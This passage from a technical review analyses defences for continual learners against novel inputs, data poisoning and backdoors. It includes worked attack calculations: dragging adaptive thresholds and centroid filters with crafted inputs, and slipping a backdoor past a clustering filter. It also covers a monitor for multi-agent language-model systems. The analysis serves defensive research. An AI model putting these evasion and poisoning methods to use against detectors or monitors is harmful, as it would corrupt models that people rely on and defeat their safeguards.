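Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez applied an adaptive threshold to SHELS, a learner that scores how similar an input is to each class. SHELS treats an input as new if its score is more than one standard deviation below the class's mean score. They kept this rule but adjusted the number of standard deviations. The table shows how many examples of a new MNIST digit each version detected. The cut-off in the last column was chosen using the new digit, which a real learner could not do.

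| New-digit examples detected (%) | One standard deviation | Held-out classes | Chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 digits known | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.6 |
| 6 digits known | 56.6 | 67.8 | 85.5 |
| 7 digits known | 28.1 | 39.4 | 66.2 |

Detection got worse as the learner added digits, whichever cut-off it used. The adjusted cut-off adapted too slowly. As the number of known digits rose from five to seven, the best cut-off moved from 1.55 to 0.59 standard deviations below the mean, while the running average moved only from 1.56 to 1.36. Detection figures also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 29 points.

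A better cut-off would not have solved the whole problem, because the scores of known and new digits overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them well. With seven known digits, the cut-off chosen in hindsight detected 66% of new examples, but the learner then classified only 58% of the known digits correctly.

With five known MNIST digits, Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez's method raised accuracy on known digits from 84.9% to 92.8% but reduced detection. They describe the opposite trade-off, with better detection and slightly lower accuracy on known classes. The method also has to store all the earlier training data to recalculate the scores after each update. An attacker who corrupted that stored data could widen the spread of a class's scores and so loosen its cut-off.

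Another approach gives every class its own boundary. In *Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) surround each class with a sphere in feature space, centred on the mean of its examples. Training pulls the class's own examples inside the sphere and pushes examples of other classes in the same task at least a set margin outside it. The learner assigns an input to the class with the nearest centre if the input lies within that class's sphere, and otherwise labels it unknown. Each task adds new spheres to the ones already stored.

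With only five training images for each class added after the first task, the method reached an AUC of 69.7% on bird photographs (CUB-200) and 76.2% on miniImageNet. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random unknown input as more suspicious than a random known one, so guessing would score 50%. The average false positive rates were 70% and 71%. In tests like these, that usually means the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of known ones. The eight other detectors in the comparison had rates of about 90% or more, but accepting 70% of unknown inputs still offers little protection.

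The learner also groups similar unknown inputs and gives each group a temporary label and its own sphere, so it can recognise later inputs that fall inside. An attacker could exploit this by sending many similar inputs until the learner creates a sphere for them. Li and colleagues tested only unseen classes, not deliberate attacks of this kind.

### Resetting the cut-off as behaviour changes

In network security, normal traffic and attacks both change over time. Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing (2026) designed *ACORN-IDS* to detect intrusions without labelled attacks. It needs only a small set of known clean traffic and a large unlabelled stream.

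The system divides the stream into clusters and treats a cluster as normal if it contains at least one clean example. It trains a feature extractor to separate normal clusters from the rest. It then learns a compressed description of the clean features and scores each new input by how badly that description reconstructs it. After each task, it recalculates the cut-off on clean data that it has held back:

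$$\tau = \mu + 2\sigma$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this rule refuses about 2.3% of legitimate traffic.

Fuhrman and colleagues tested ACORN-IDS on five sets of recorded traffic, with new attack types in each task. They measured F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When normal traffic also changed, ACORN-IDS averaged an F1 of 57.2% on attack types from future tasks, compared with 58.7% for SLAD, another novelty detector, and 55.6% for a much simpler method based on principal component analysis. ACORN-IDS had a clearer advantage on attack types that had already appeared in the stream. Because the other score-based detectors set their cut-offs in the same way, these comparisons don't show how much the resetting contributed.

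Using trusted data makes the cut-off harder to manipulate, because an attacker can't move it just by sending suspicious traffic. The feature extractor is more exposed, because the system trains on an attacker's traffic as normal if it resembles normal traffic closely enough to share a cluster with one clean example. The recorded attacks were not designed to exploit this weakness.

*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) protects a different kind of system, a group of language-model agents that work together by exchanging messages. It measures how far the agents' behaviour in each round is from the average of normal behaviour, allowing for the usual spread. The threshold starts at the 95th percentile of normal distances. After every round, OpenEvoShield mixes the latest value into the running average with a small weight, about 0.0001 when behaviour is stable. A separate component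 that learns to recognise attacks updates ten times as fast.

The slow rate makes the threshold hard to manipulate, but the threshold also hardly adapts. With a weight of 0.0001, 100 rounds move an average only about 1% of the way to a new value. The system raises the weight when normal behaviour shifts, and in one example the weight reached 0.00038. Even at that weight for all 100 rounds, the average would move less than 4% of the way.

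In a 100-round simulation, OpenEvoShield detected 61.8% of new types of attack in the last 30 rounds, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. An intrusion detector that kept training with the weight penalty EWC detected 19.3%. Removing the module that updates the normal boundary raised the false positive rate to 14.5%. But that module also contains a language model that scores the agents' messages, so the slow averaging may have contributed little. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the detector works.

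| Method | How it sets the cut-off | What researchers tested it against |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural rejection | Once | Attacks designed around the defence |
| CPR | Once | Attacks designed around the defence |
| Held-out classes | Adjusts it after each new class | New classes |
| Spheres around classes | Adds a radius for each new class | New classes |
| ACORN-IDS | Recalculates it after each task | Recorded attacks, including new types |
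| OpenEvoShield | Averages slowly after every round | Simulated attacks, including new types |

Both methods tested against an informed attacker use a fixed threshold. None of the four methods with a changing threshold was tested against an attacker trying to move it.

### How an attacker can move the threshold

A simple adaptive rule shows what such an attacker could do. Suppose an operator wants to refuse 5% of inputs and updates the threshold θ after each one:

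$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1\,(r_t - 0.05)$$

Here r is 1 if the system refused the input and 0 if it accepted it. A refusal raises the threshold by 0.095, and an acceptance lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when the system refuses one input in 20. This kind of rule is called quantile tracking, because the threshold follows the score that 95% of inputs fall below, even if the scores drift.

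If the scores of legitimate inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the threshold settles near 1.645. Suppose an attacker sends 20 clearly suspicious inputs in a row. The system refuses them all, but if it counts them as legitimate, the threshold rises by 1.9 to 3.545. An attack input with a score of 3, previously refused, would then get through. Inputs with that score would keep getting through for about the next 109 inputs, and the threshold needs at least 380 acceptances to return to where it started.

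The attacker can also lower the threshold. If they send 100 harmless-looking inputs that the system accepts, the threshold falls from 1.645 to 1.145. The system then refuses 12.6% of legitimate inputs instead of 5%.

If the rule ignored refused inputs, only acceptances would change the threshold, and it would keep falling. The operator needs another way to tell which refusals were mistakes, such as having people check a sample of them, or has to set the threshold on trusted data, as ACORN-IDS does. Smaller steps would slow both the attacker and the response to genuine drift.

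### What the long-run guarantee covers

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), uses a similar update and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single one, using a cut-off based on the scores of past examples. An error occurs when the set leaves out the true label. The adaptive version adjusts the error level it aims for after each prediction:

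$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the current working level, γ is the step size, and err is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. An error lowers the working level, which makes the next set larger. After T predictions, the average error rate satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

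If the target and starting level are both 5% and the step size is 0.1, the average is within 1.05 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions. This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one an attacker chooses.

The guarantee covers only the average over the whole sequence, so errors can cluster in one period or one class. It also requires the true label after each prediction, which a deployed classifier often doesn't get.

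Quantile tracking has a similar property. Adding up its updates shows that the average refusal rate differs from 5% by the threshold's net movement divided by 0.1T, so the difference shrinks towards zero as T grows if the threshold stays within a limited range. The 20-input attack is consistent with this, since 20 refusals followed by 380 acceptances give a refusal rate of exactly 5%. But every refused input was a decoy and some of the accepted ones may have been real attacks, so controlling the refusal rate does not control how many attacks the system misses.

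### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

A system can reject a suspicious input without working out its true class, but this makes defence only somewhat easier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier, with no reject option, that is equally robust to changes of size ε/2.

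The classifier first runs the detector on the input and uses any class it returns. If the detector refuses the input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of that input for any point the detector accepts, and uses that point's class.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2, and the detector is robust on the original. The search will find at least one accepted point, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and so at most ε from the original. Within that distance, a robust detector either refuses or gives the correct class, so the class it gives an accepted point is correct.

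The search could take an impractical amount of computing, so it is not a useful way to build classifiers, but Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8/255, then a classifier exists that is robust on 90% against changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier at the time was robust on about 79%. More computing alone had not closed such gaps, and the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so the claim about the detector should be doubted as much as a claim of 90% for a classifier.

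Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Other researchers had already broken many of these defences with better attacks.

CPR's result passes the test because being robust on about 57% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 implies a classifier that is robust on 57% at 4/255, well below the 79% that researchers had already achieved. The result could still be wrong, but it doesn't imply an unexplained breakthrough.

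The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier robust to changes of size ε/2 can become a detector robust to changes of size ε if it refuses every input that has a differently classified point within ε/2. CPR makes a similar check, but its quick PGD search may miss such a point, and its radius is smaller, about 1.4/255 on CIFAR-10 where the proof would require 4/255. The full radius would cause many more false rejections, because the system would refuse every unaltered image on which the classifier was not robust.

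The theorem doesn't cover recognising new classes, which are not small changes to familiar inputs. It does apply to each version of a continual learner, because an adaptive threshold is a fixed cut-off at any given moment. Resetting the threshold can limit false rejections as the data change, but it can't make a detector more robust than the reduction allows.

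## Filtering individual training examples before they are learned

Refusing a suspicious input at prediction time protects a single answer. A continual learner also trains on some of the data it receives, so one bad example can affect many later answers. An operator can therefore filter out examples that look too unusual before the learner trains on them.

The filter needs a standard for which examples are usual. If that standard comes from the current model, the examples the filter accepts change the model, which in turn changes what the filter accepts next. An attacker can exploit this feedback loop with a series of examples that each pass the filter and shift the model slightly.

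In the earlier example of classes on a line, 100 genuine examples put the mean of class B at 4. Suppose a filter accepts an example labelled B only if it lies within 2 units of that mean. If the filter is fixed, an attacker still needs 100 points placed at 2 to pull the mean down to 3, as before, and can never pull it below 2. If the filter is instead re-centred on the mean after each accepted point, the attacker can place each new point slightly lower than the last. About 65 points then pull the mean down to 3, and further points can pull it down without limit.

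### How fast an attacker can drag the filter

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the speed of this drift for a centroid detector. The detector accepts any point within a distance r of the mean of its training data, then trains on that point. The attacker wants it to accept a malicious input outside this radius. They know exactly how the detector works and can send new data, but they can't alter data already stored.

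The most effective point that the detector will still accept lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious input. Suppose every new point x has weight 1/n, so that the centre c moves to

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

A point on the edge is r away from the centre, so it moves the centre by r/n. The accepted region moves too, and the next point can again sit a full r ahead. After i points, the centre has moved by

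$$d_i = r\,\frac{i}{n}$$

If n is 100, then 300 points move the centre by three radii. A malicious input that started four radii from the centre is now on the edge, so the detector accepts it.

The attack is much slower if the detector gives all past points equal weight. After n original points, the first attack point has weight 1/(n + 1), the next 1/(n + 2), and so on:

$$d_i = r\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; r\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

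With equal weighting, moving the centre by three radii takes about n(e³ − 1) points, or roughly 1,900 when n is 100. But equal weighting also slows the response to genuine change, as a slowly averaged threshold does.

A detector with limited memory could instead replace the stored point most similar to the new one, which keeps the memory more varied. Kloft and Laskov found in simulations that the drift was still linear, and faster when the data had more dimensions. They also tested this version on real web traffic, starting from 250 normal requests and trying to get 20 known exploits accepted. Each attempt succeeded after they had replaced at most 35% of the stored requests.

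### Limiting the attacker's share

These calculations assume that the attacker sends all the new data. If they send only a share ν of it, legitimate points pull the centre back. Suppose the centre has moved d radii from its original position. Each attack point moves it 1/n of a radius further away, and each legitimate point moves it back by d/n of a radius on average. The movements balance when ν = (1 − ν)d, so the expected displacement can't exceed

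$$d = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who controls 10% of the data can move the centre by only 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it by three radii, they would need to control 75% of the data.

This limit depends on the detector accepting all legitimate points. As the accepted region moves, it leaves some of them behind, and these are the points that would have pulled the centre back most strongly. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. If the detector starts refusing more than a share α of legitimate traffic, the operator restores a safe version and pauses learning. The limit on the expected displacement becomes

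$$d \le \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With ν at 10% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii instead of 0.111, so the cap preserves most of the protection.

For the 20 web exploits, the formula implied that an attacker would need about 5% to 15% of the traffic. In one case it gave 15.2%, and a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic but succeeded with 16%.

Like ACORN-IDS, the cap relies on some traffic known to be legitimate. The proof also assumes that legitimate data stay centred on the same point. In a continual learner, a genuine change in the data can also raise the false alarm rate, and the operator would then pause learning when the model most needs to adapt.

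### Filters that never move

An operator can break the feedback loop by building the filter from trusted data and not updating it afterwards. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied four such fixed filters in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. Their learner was a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, which they updated after each accepted example.

| Filter | What it accepts |
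|---|---|
| Norm | Inputs whose feature vector is no longer than a set limit |
| Labelling oracle | Inputs within that limit, with labels from someone other than the attacker |
| Distance to centroid | Examples close to the trusted mean of their labelled class |
| Slab | Examples close to that mean, measured only along the line joining the two class means |

A semi-online attacker knows the whole data stream in advance, can insert examples anywhere, and wants the final model to match a chosen target. A fully online attacker, which is more realistic, knows only the data so far, can insert examples only at set times, and tries to cause errors throughout the stream.

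The semi-online attacker's success depends on which directions accepted examples can push the model's weights. An update moves the weights in the direction of the input's feature vector if the label is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Suppose the trusted positive examples have a mean of (2, 0) and the trusted negative examples have a mean of (−2, 0). A good model has a positive weight on the first feature, and the attacker wants to make that weight negative.

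If the centroid filter accepts anything within 3 units of the class mean, the attacker can submit (−1, 0) with a positive label, which pushes the weight down. If the cut-off is 1, every accepted positive example has a first feature of at least 1, and every accepted negative example has one of −1 or less. All of these examples push the weight up, so no amount of poison can push it down.

Wang and colleagues prove that poisoning is fast when the filter accepts short vectors in the direction the attacker needs. Getting ten times closer to the target then takes a fixed number of extra examples. The norm filter always allows fast poisoning because it accepts short vectors in every direction. Poisoning is impossible when all the accepted examples push away from the target, as in the example with a cut-off of 1. In other cases, an attack may be fast, slow or impossible, depending on the target and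 the shape of the accepted region.

Experiments on four datasets broadly agreed with the theory. The slab filter was the strongest and could block attacks at cut-offs that kept 70% to 80% of clean examples. The number of dimensions probably explains its advantage over the centroid filter. If clean examples vary by about 1 unit in each of 100 dimensions, a typical one lies about 10 units from its class mean. A centroid filter must accept examples that far away, even if the two class means are only 4 units apart. A slab filter can be much stricter because it measures distance only along the line between the means, where the typical distance is about 1.

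However, the slab filter places almost no restriction on the other directions. In the experiments, the attacker tried to reverse the entire model, which the filter is well suited to prevent, but a backdoor trigger on an unrelated feature might pass. Wang and colleagues left backdoors and neural networks to future work.

A fully online attacker's success also depends on how quickly clean data repair the damage. In a problem with a single feature, an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples, even if the norm filter is the only defence. In a problem with 10,000 features, where each clean example contains information about just one feature and so corrects just one weight, a poisoned example can shift all the weights. The same attacker can then almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

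In tests where poison made up 10% of the stream, errors were highest on film reviews and lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features. The best cut-offs usually kept 70% or 90% of clean examples. Stricter cut-offs removed so much clean data that the model learned more slowly.

### Proving a limit on an attacker who adapts

Even with a fixed filter, an attacker can watch how the model responds and choose each new example accordingly. Testing a few such attacks can't rule out a more damaging one. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate a certificate, a proven upper limit on the average damage that any attacker of this kind can do in the long run.

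In their model, each new example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who knows the model's whole history and can submit anything in an allowed set. The allowed set can represent a filter. The proof uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible model θ. Suppose that, for every model and every allowed poison example,

$$\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \le C$$

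Here ℓ is the damage done by the current model, θ′ is the model after the next update, and the expectation covers both clean and poisoned examples. The function λ works like a budget, because damage above C at one step has to use up some of it. When the inequalities for T steps are added together, the intermediate values of λ cancel:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta_t)] \le C + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta_1)]-\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta_{T+1})]}{T}$$

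If λ stays within a limited range, the last term shrinks towards zero, leaving C as the upper bound on average damage. Any suitable λ gives a valid bound, so Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for one that makes C small. They also use the certificate to choose the learner's settings, such as its learning rate and the strength of its penalty on large weights. A setting that lowers C may reduce performance on clean data, so they weigh the reduction in C against that loss.

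The demonstrations are small. One estimates the mean of 20-dimensional data, and the others train linear models on 30 features that Bose and colleagues extracted from images or text with pre-trained networks. Each image task had two classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, and the attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the data. The text models predicted how helpful or correct people would rate a chatbot's answers. In the image tests, the damage from gradient attacks and label flipping stayed below the certified limit. Any gap between the damage and the limit could mean that the attacks were weak or that the limit was loose.

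The certificate assumes that clean data come from one unchanging distribution, but a continual learner's data change from task to task. It also covers only the linear model, with the feature extractor held fixed. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

### Purifying each task and recovering some of the data

A filter for neural networks can use features from a fixed network instead of the original inputs. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* to remove backdoored images from each new task. Their system has a large pre-trained network that never changes and a small classifier, called an expert, for each task. The system freezes each expert after training it.

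The filter first marks as suspicious any image whose label doesn't belong to the current task. It then groups the images in each class into two clusters by their features. Images that share a trigger should resemble one another, so the filter keeps the more spread-out cluster and marks the tighter one as suspicious. To avoid splitting a class that naturally has two varieties, it keeps the whole class if the smaller cluster contains more than 35% of the images and the class isn't unusually large. It also keeps any class with fewer than ten images.

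The system then tries to recover some of the suspicious images:

1. It trains the new expert on the images that the filter kept.
2. It gives each suspicious image a new label, using the prediction of the most confident expert.
3. It accepts the new label if the image would change the classifier in nearly the same direction as a typical member of that class.
4. It trains the expert again on the kept and recovered images together.

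At prediction time, the system finds the class prototype nearest to an input's features and uses the expert for that class.

Because the main network is frozen, poisoned examples that pass the filter can't change the features used for clustering. The filter also restarts with each task, which avoids the slow drift that affects a centroid detector. But freezing an expert also preserves any backdoor it has learned, much as DER preserves false associations.

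The experiments covered three backdoor attacks on three image datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned in each task. In all nine combinations of attack and dataset, the trigger worked on no more than 1.2% of test images, and accuracy on clean images was about 91% or higher. Each result comes from a single training run. A separate test of the system's parts used three runs on CIFAR-100, with a small white square as the trigger.

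| Results on CIFAR-100 (%) | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Experts without the defence | 89.9 | 27.5 |
| Defence without separate experts | 35.0 | 0.10 |
| Experts and filter, no recovery | 91.4 | 0.14 |
| Full system | 91.2 | 0.08 |

The filter provides almost all of the protection, and the separate experts provide most of the accuracy. Adding recovery changed the results by no more than the normal variation between runs. In another experiment, where the system chose the most confident expert instead of the one with the nearest prototype, recovery raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%. Its benefit may depend on how the system chooses an expert.

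The check in step 3 also amounts to comparing the image's features with those of the typical member. It compares their gradients, which give the direction of change for the classifier's weights. For the weights of the assigned class, the gradient is (p − 1)h, where p is the predicted probability of that class and h is the image's features. Since p − 1 is negative for both the image and the typical member, it doesn't affect whether their gradients point the same way. Lin and colleagues refer to this cancellation.

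The poisoned images may have been unusually easy to find. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker relabelled every poisoned image as class 0, which belongs to the first of five tasks. That label is not valid in the other four tasks, so the simple label check catches all the poison there before any clustering. If the main tests also used a single target class, they provide little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who chooses a target within each task.

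The comparison with 11 other methods is also unreliable. The new system trained for six passes over each task, while the others were set to train for one. One defence, which fine-tunes the model, scored 39.2% on CIFAR-100 without an attack and 74.4% under attack, which is hard to explain. Two methods also have identical accuracy and attack success in one of the Tiny ImageNet tests.

Lin and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the filter works. Such an attacker could add a trigger to 40% of the images in a class without changing their labels. If the clustering separated the triggered images perfectly, the smaller cluster would hold 40% of the class. Because that exceeds 35%, the filter would keep the whole class, including every triggered image.

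### When the whole task is poisoned

All of these defences weaken when the poison is concentrated in one class. In the experiment by Pawlak and colleagues that blurred one class of CIFAR-10, the attacker corrupted only 10% of the images across all five tasks, but these made up half of the third task and all of one class. Because every image in that class was blurred, a filter that looks for unusual members of a class would not detect the blurring. Clustering would divide the class into two groups of blurred images, and the learner would train on blurred images whichever group it kept.

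Small tasks make this easier for an attacker. In a class with five training images, two poisoned images make up 40% of the data and three make up a majority. The filter designed by Lin and colleagues would not split such a class, because it skips classes with fewer than ten images.

Limits on the attacker's overall share can fail for a similar reason. The centroid formula assumes that attack points arrive at random among legitimate ones. An attacker who sends 100 of 1,000 points, spread randomly through the stream, can move the centre by at most 0.11 radii on average. If the same 100 points arrive in a row and each has a weight of 1/100, they move it by a full radius. The certificates similarly assume that each example is equally likely to be poisoned.

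A fixed filter built from trusted data can still help with an old class, but a new class may have no trusted data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* studies learners that use a penalty to stay close to their previous weights. It proves that, in some cases, no choice of penalty can guarantee that the model settles on a good solution if the attacker shifts the data in a constant fraction of tasks. This holds even when each shift is limited in size, because the poisoned data can look exactly like a legitimate new task.

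Even with trusted data, checking examples one at a time can miss a shift that affects all of them. If the values of a class follow a normal distribution and the attacker moves every example by one standard deviation, a filter that accepts anything within two standard deviations of the trusted mean would accept 84% of the poisoned examples, compared with 95% of clean ones. Comparing the class's mean with its trusted value, as in the earlier example, would reveal the shift.

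## Rejecting a whole update that looks poisoned

An operator can let the model train on a new task and then decide whether to keep the result, rather than checking examples one at a time. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a copy of the model's weights (a checkpoint) before each task, training on the task, and then testing the updated model for signs of poisoning. If the test finds any, the operator restores the checkpoint and moves on to the next task.

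Restoring the checkpoint undoes every change the task made to the weights, so the operator doesn't need to know which examples were bad. The operator must also remove anything else the task left behind, such as examples in the replay memory. If the operator waits and has to go back several tasks, the model also loses what it has learned from clean data since then. A missed backdoor may not fade on its own because, as Lin and colleagues point out, penalties that protect old knowledge can also protect the backdoor.

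A similar procedure already existed in federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines the results. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has a random group of devices test each new version of the model on their private data. Each device compares the model's errors on every class with those of recent versions, and votes to reject the update if the errors have changed more than expected from past updates. On CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters, the system detected up to 100% of backdoor attacks with a false positive rate below 5%. The testing devices had no examples of the backdoor, but together they had labelled data from many sources. A continual learner that keeps no old data can't check its old classes this way.

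### Measuring how much a task changed the network

The detector that Pawlak and colleagues designed needs only the new task's data and the two versions of the model, from before and after training. It works as follows:

1. It runs the new data through both versions and records the activations, which are the outputs of each layer.
2. It averages each layer's activations over all the data and measures the distance between the old and new averages.
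3. It adds up these distances from the first layer to the last, keeping a running total.
4. It draws a straight line from the first running total to the last and measures the line's angle above the horizontal.

The running total usually grows faster when the task is poisoned, which makes the angle steeper. If β is the angle, L is the number of layers, dₗ is the distance at layer l, and the layers are one unit apart on the graph, then

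$$\tan\beta = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L} d_l$$

The detector therefore measures the average change per layer, leaving out the first. For example, if the distances in a five-layer network are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the running total rises from 1 to 9 over four steps. The average rise is 2, which gives an angle of about 63°. Distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give an average rise of 3.5 and an angle of about 74°.

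The operator flags the task if its angle exceeds a threshold α. To set α, the operator trains several times on an early task assumed to be clean, using different random seeds, and combines the resulting angles. This early task should have as many classes as the later ones. Pawlak and colleagues used their second task because the first had 50 classes and the others had ten each.

If an attacker has poisoned that early task, α may be too high to catch later attacks. Poisoning the first task also did the most lasting harm in their experiments, although they argue that operators have more control over that task than over later ones.

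Pawlak and colleagues tried five ways of combining the angles. In the tests, they blurred either five or all ten classes in the fourth task of an LwF learner on CIFAR-100. The table's interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the angles. The 0% in the first row is calculated from the overall accuracy.

| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged (%) | Flagged with ten classes blurred (%) | Flagged with five classes blurred (%) |
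|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle plus interquartile range | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Largest angle | 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 2 | 85 | 70 |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 9 | 95 | 70 |
| 75th percentile | 20 | 95 | 80 |

Blurring five classes is harder to detect because it alters fewer images. The averaging in step 2 probably makes detection harder still, since the unblurred images dilute the change. Blurring five classes also did more harm to later tasks.

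The 90th percentile gave the best overall accuracy, but Pawlak and colleagues could see that only after running the tests. Their main results use the largest angle, and overall accuracy was 92.3% when all ten classes were blurred and 86.2% when five were.

### How many flagged tasks are really poisoned

How good those accuracies are depends on the share of test tasks that were clean, which Pawlak and colleagues state was 92%. If so, calling every task clean would score 92%, about as well as the detector did against the easier attack and better than it did against the harder one.

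However, the stated mix doesn't fit the detailed results. With 92% clean tasks, the two accuracies would imply false rejection rates of about 7% and 12%. The clean tasks and the threshold were apparently the same in both tests, so the rates should be equal. The detailed results also give 97.8% accuracy on clean tasks, which means a false rejection rate of about 2%. A mix of 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones would explain the accuracies at all five thresholds.

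The following figures are calculations based on that mix, using the largest angle as the threshold.

| | Ten classes blurred | Five classes blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks flagged | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Clean tasks flagged | 1 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Flagged tasks that were poisoned | 94% | 92% |
| The same share if 92% of tasks were clean | 76% | 70% |
| The same share if 99% of tasks were clean | 27% | 21% |

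Calling every task clean would score only 69% on this mix, so the detector is useful. In a stream where 92% of tasks were clean, it would score about 96% against the easier attack and 95% against the harder one. But if attacks are rare, most of the tasks it flags will be clean.

The false rejection rate is also uncertain, because it is based on one mistake in 45 tasks. The true rate could be nearly 12%, in which case only about a third of flagged tasks would be poisoned in a stream where 92% of tasks are clean. The test may also have been too easy. The clean tasks were all the ten-class tasks from several random splits of the data, which would include second tasks like the one that set the threshold. If the same training runs were used to set the threshold and to test it, none of those second tasks could have exceeded the largest angle.

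Pawlak and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could use a milder blur, which would be less likely to trigger the detector but would also do less damage.

### What a rejection costs

When an operator rejects a task in class-incremental learning, the model never learns that task's classes. The last row below is an estimate of the effect on accuracy, based on the accuracies that Pawlak and colleagues report for LwF. It assumes that the model scores zero on the rejected task and keeps its unattacked accuracy on all the others.

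| Overall accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60.5 | 48.8 | 41.3 |
| Accept the task, all its classes blurred | 57.8 | 39.1 | 29.7 |
| Accept the task, half its classes blurred | 46.0 | 39.9 | 35.1 |
| Reject the task | 50.5 | 38.5 | 33.5 |

Rejecting the poisoned task raises overall accuracy in only two of the six cases. On CIFAR-100, where Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector, rejection gives slightly lower accuracy than accepting either kind of poison, because a model trained on blurred images still learns something about the classes in them. Rejecting a clean CIFAR-100 task by mistake would lower accuracy by about ten points.

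The actual loss of accuracy from rejecting an update may be a little smaller, since a model with fewer classes to separate may do better on the ones it has. Rejection also makes more sense against a backdoor, because the harm a backdoor does barely shows in overall accuracy. For ordinary poisoning, the main benefit of a rollback is that the operator can look for clean data on the same classes and train on that instead.

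An attacker can also exploit the rejections to stop the model from learning. *FLShield* (2023), which proposes another defence for federated learning, warns that if poison affects the shared model in every round, a server that rejects every bad model will never update it. In a continual learner, crude poison that the detector always catches could stop the model from learning a new class. Malicious devices can also block clean updates in Andreina and colleagues' system by voting against them, so the system relies on most devices being honest.

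Rejecting whole tasks is particularly wasteful when each contains only a little poison, as in the attacks that Lin and colleagues counter by filtering individual images.

### Why a large update may be innocent

A detector that looks for large changes can also flag legitimate ones. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that legitimate data in a stream also change, so a system can't treat all data that differ from its training set as an attack.

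An earlier attack can create the same problem. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan show this for learners that penalise changes to their weights. After task t, such a learner's new weights are the values of w that minimise

$$F_t(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})$$

Here F is the average loss on the new task's data, and the second term is the penalty. The matrix H sets how strongly the penalty limits changes to the weights in each direction, and EWC is one way of choosing it. If H is zero, the model fits the new data regardless of its old weights. As H grows towards infinity, the weights stop changing. Hu and Duan therefore treat rejecting a task as the extreme case of penalising change.

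Suppose the model has a single weight whose correct value is 0, and each task's data give an estimate of that value. With a squared loss and H equal to 1, each update moves the weight halfway from its current value to the estimate. An attacker poisons the second and third tasks so that their estimates are 8, and the learner accepts every update.

| Task | Value the data suggest | Weight after the update | Size of the update |
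|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, poisoned | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, poisoned | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4, clean | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, clean | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The fourth task, which repairs the model, causes a larger update than the third, which damages it. An operator who rejected every update larger than 2.5 from this point on would reject the repair while keeping the poisoned update. A large update can come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that is correcting earlier poison, which Hu and Duan call the attribution dilemma.

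### Comparing two consecutive tasks

To avoid this problem, Hu and Duan combine the last two updates into one score:

$$d_t=\left\lVert D^1 u_t-D^2 u_{t-1}\right\rVert$$

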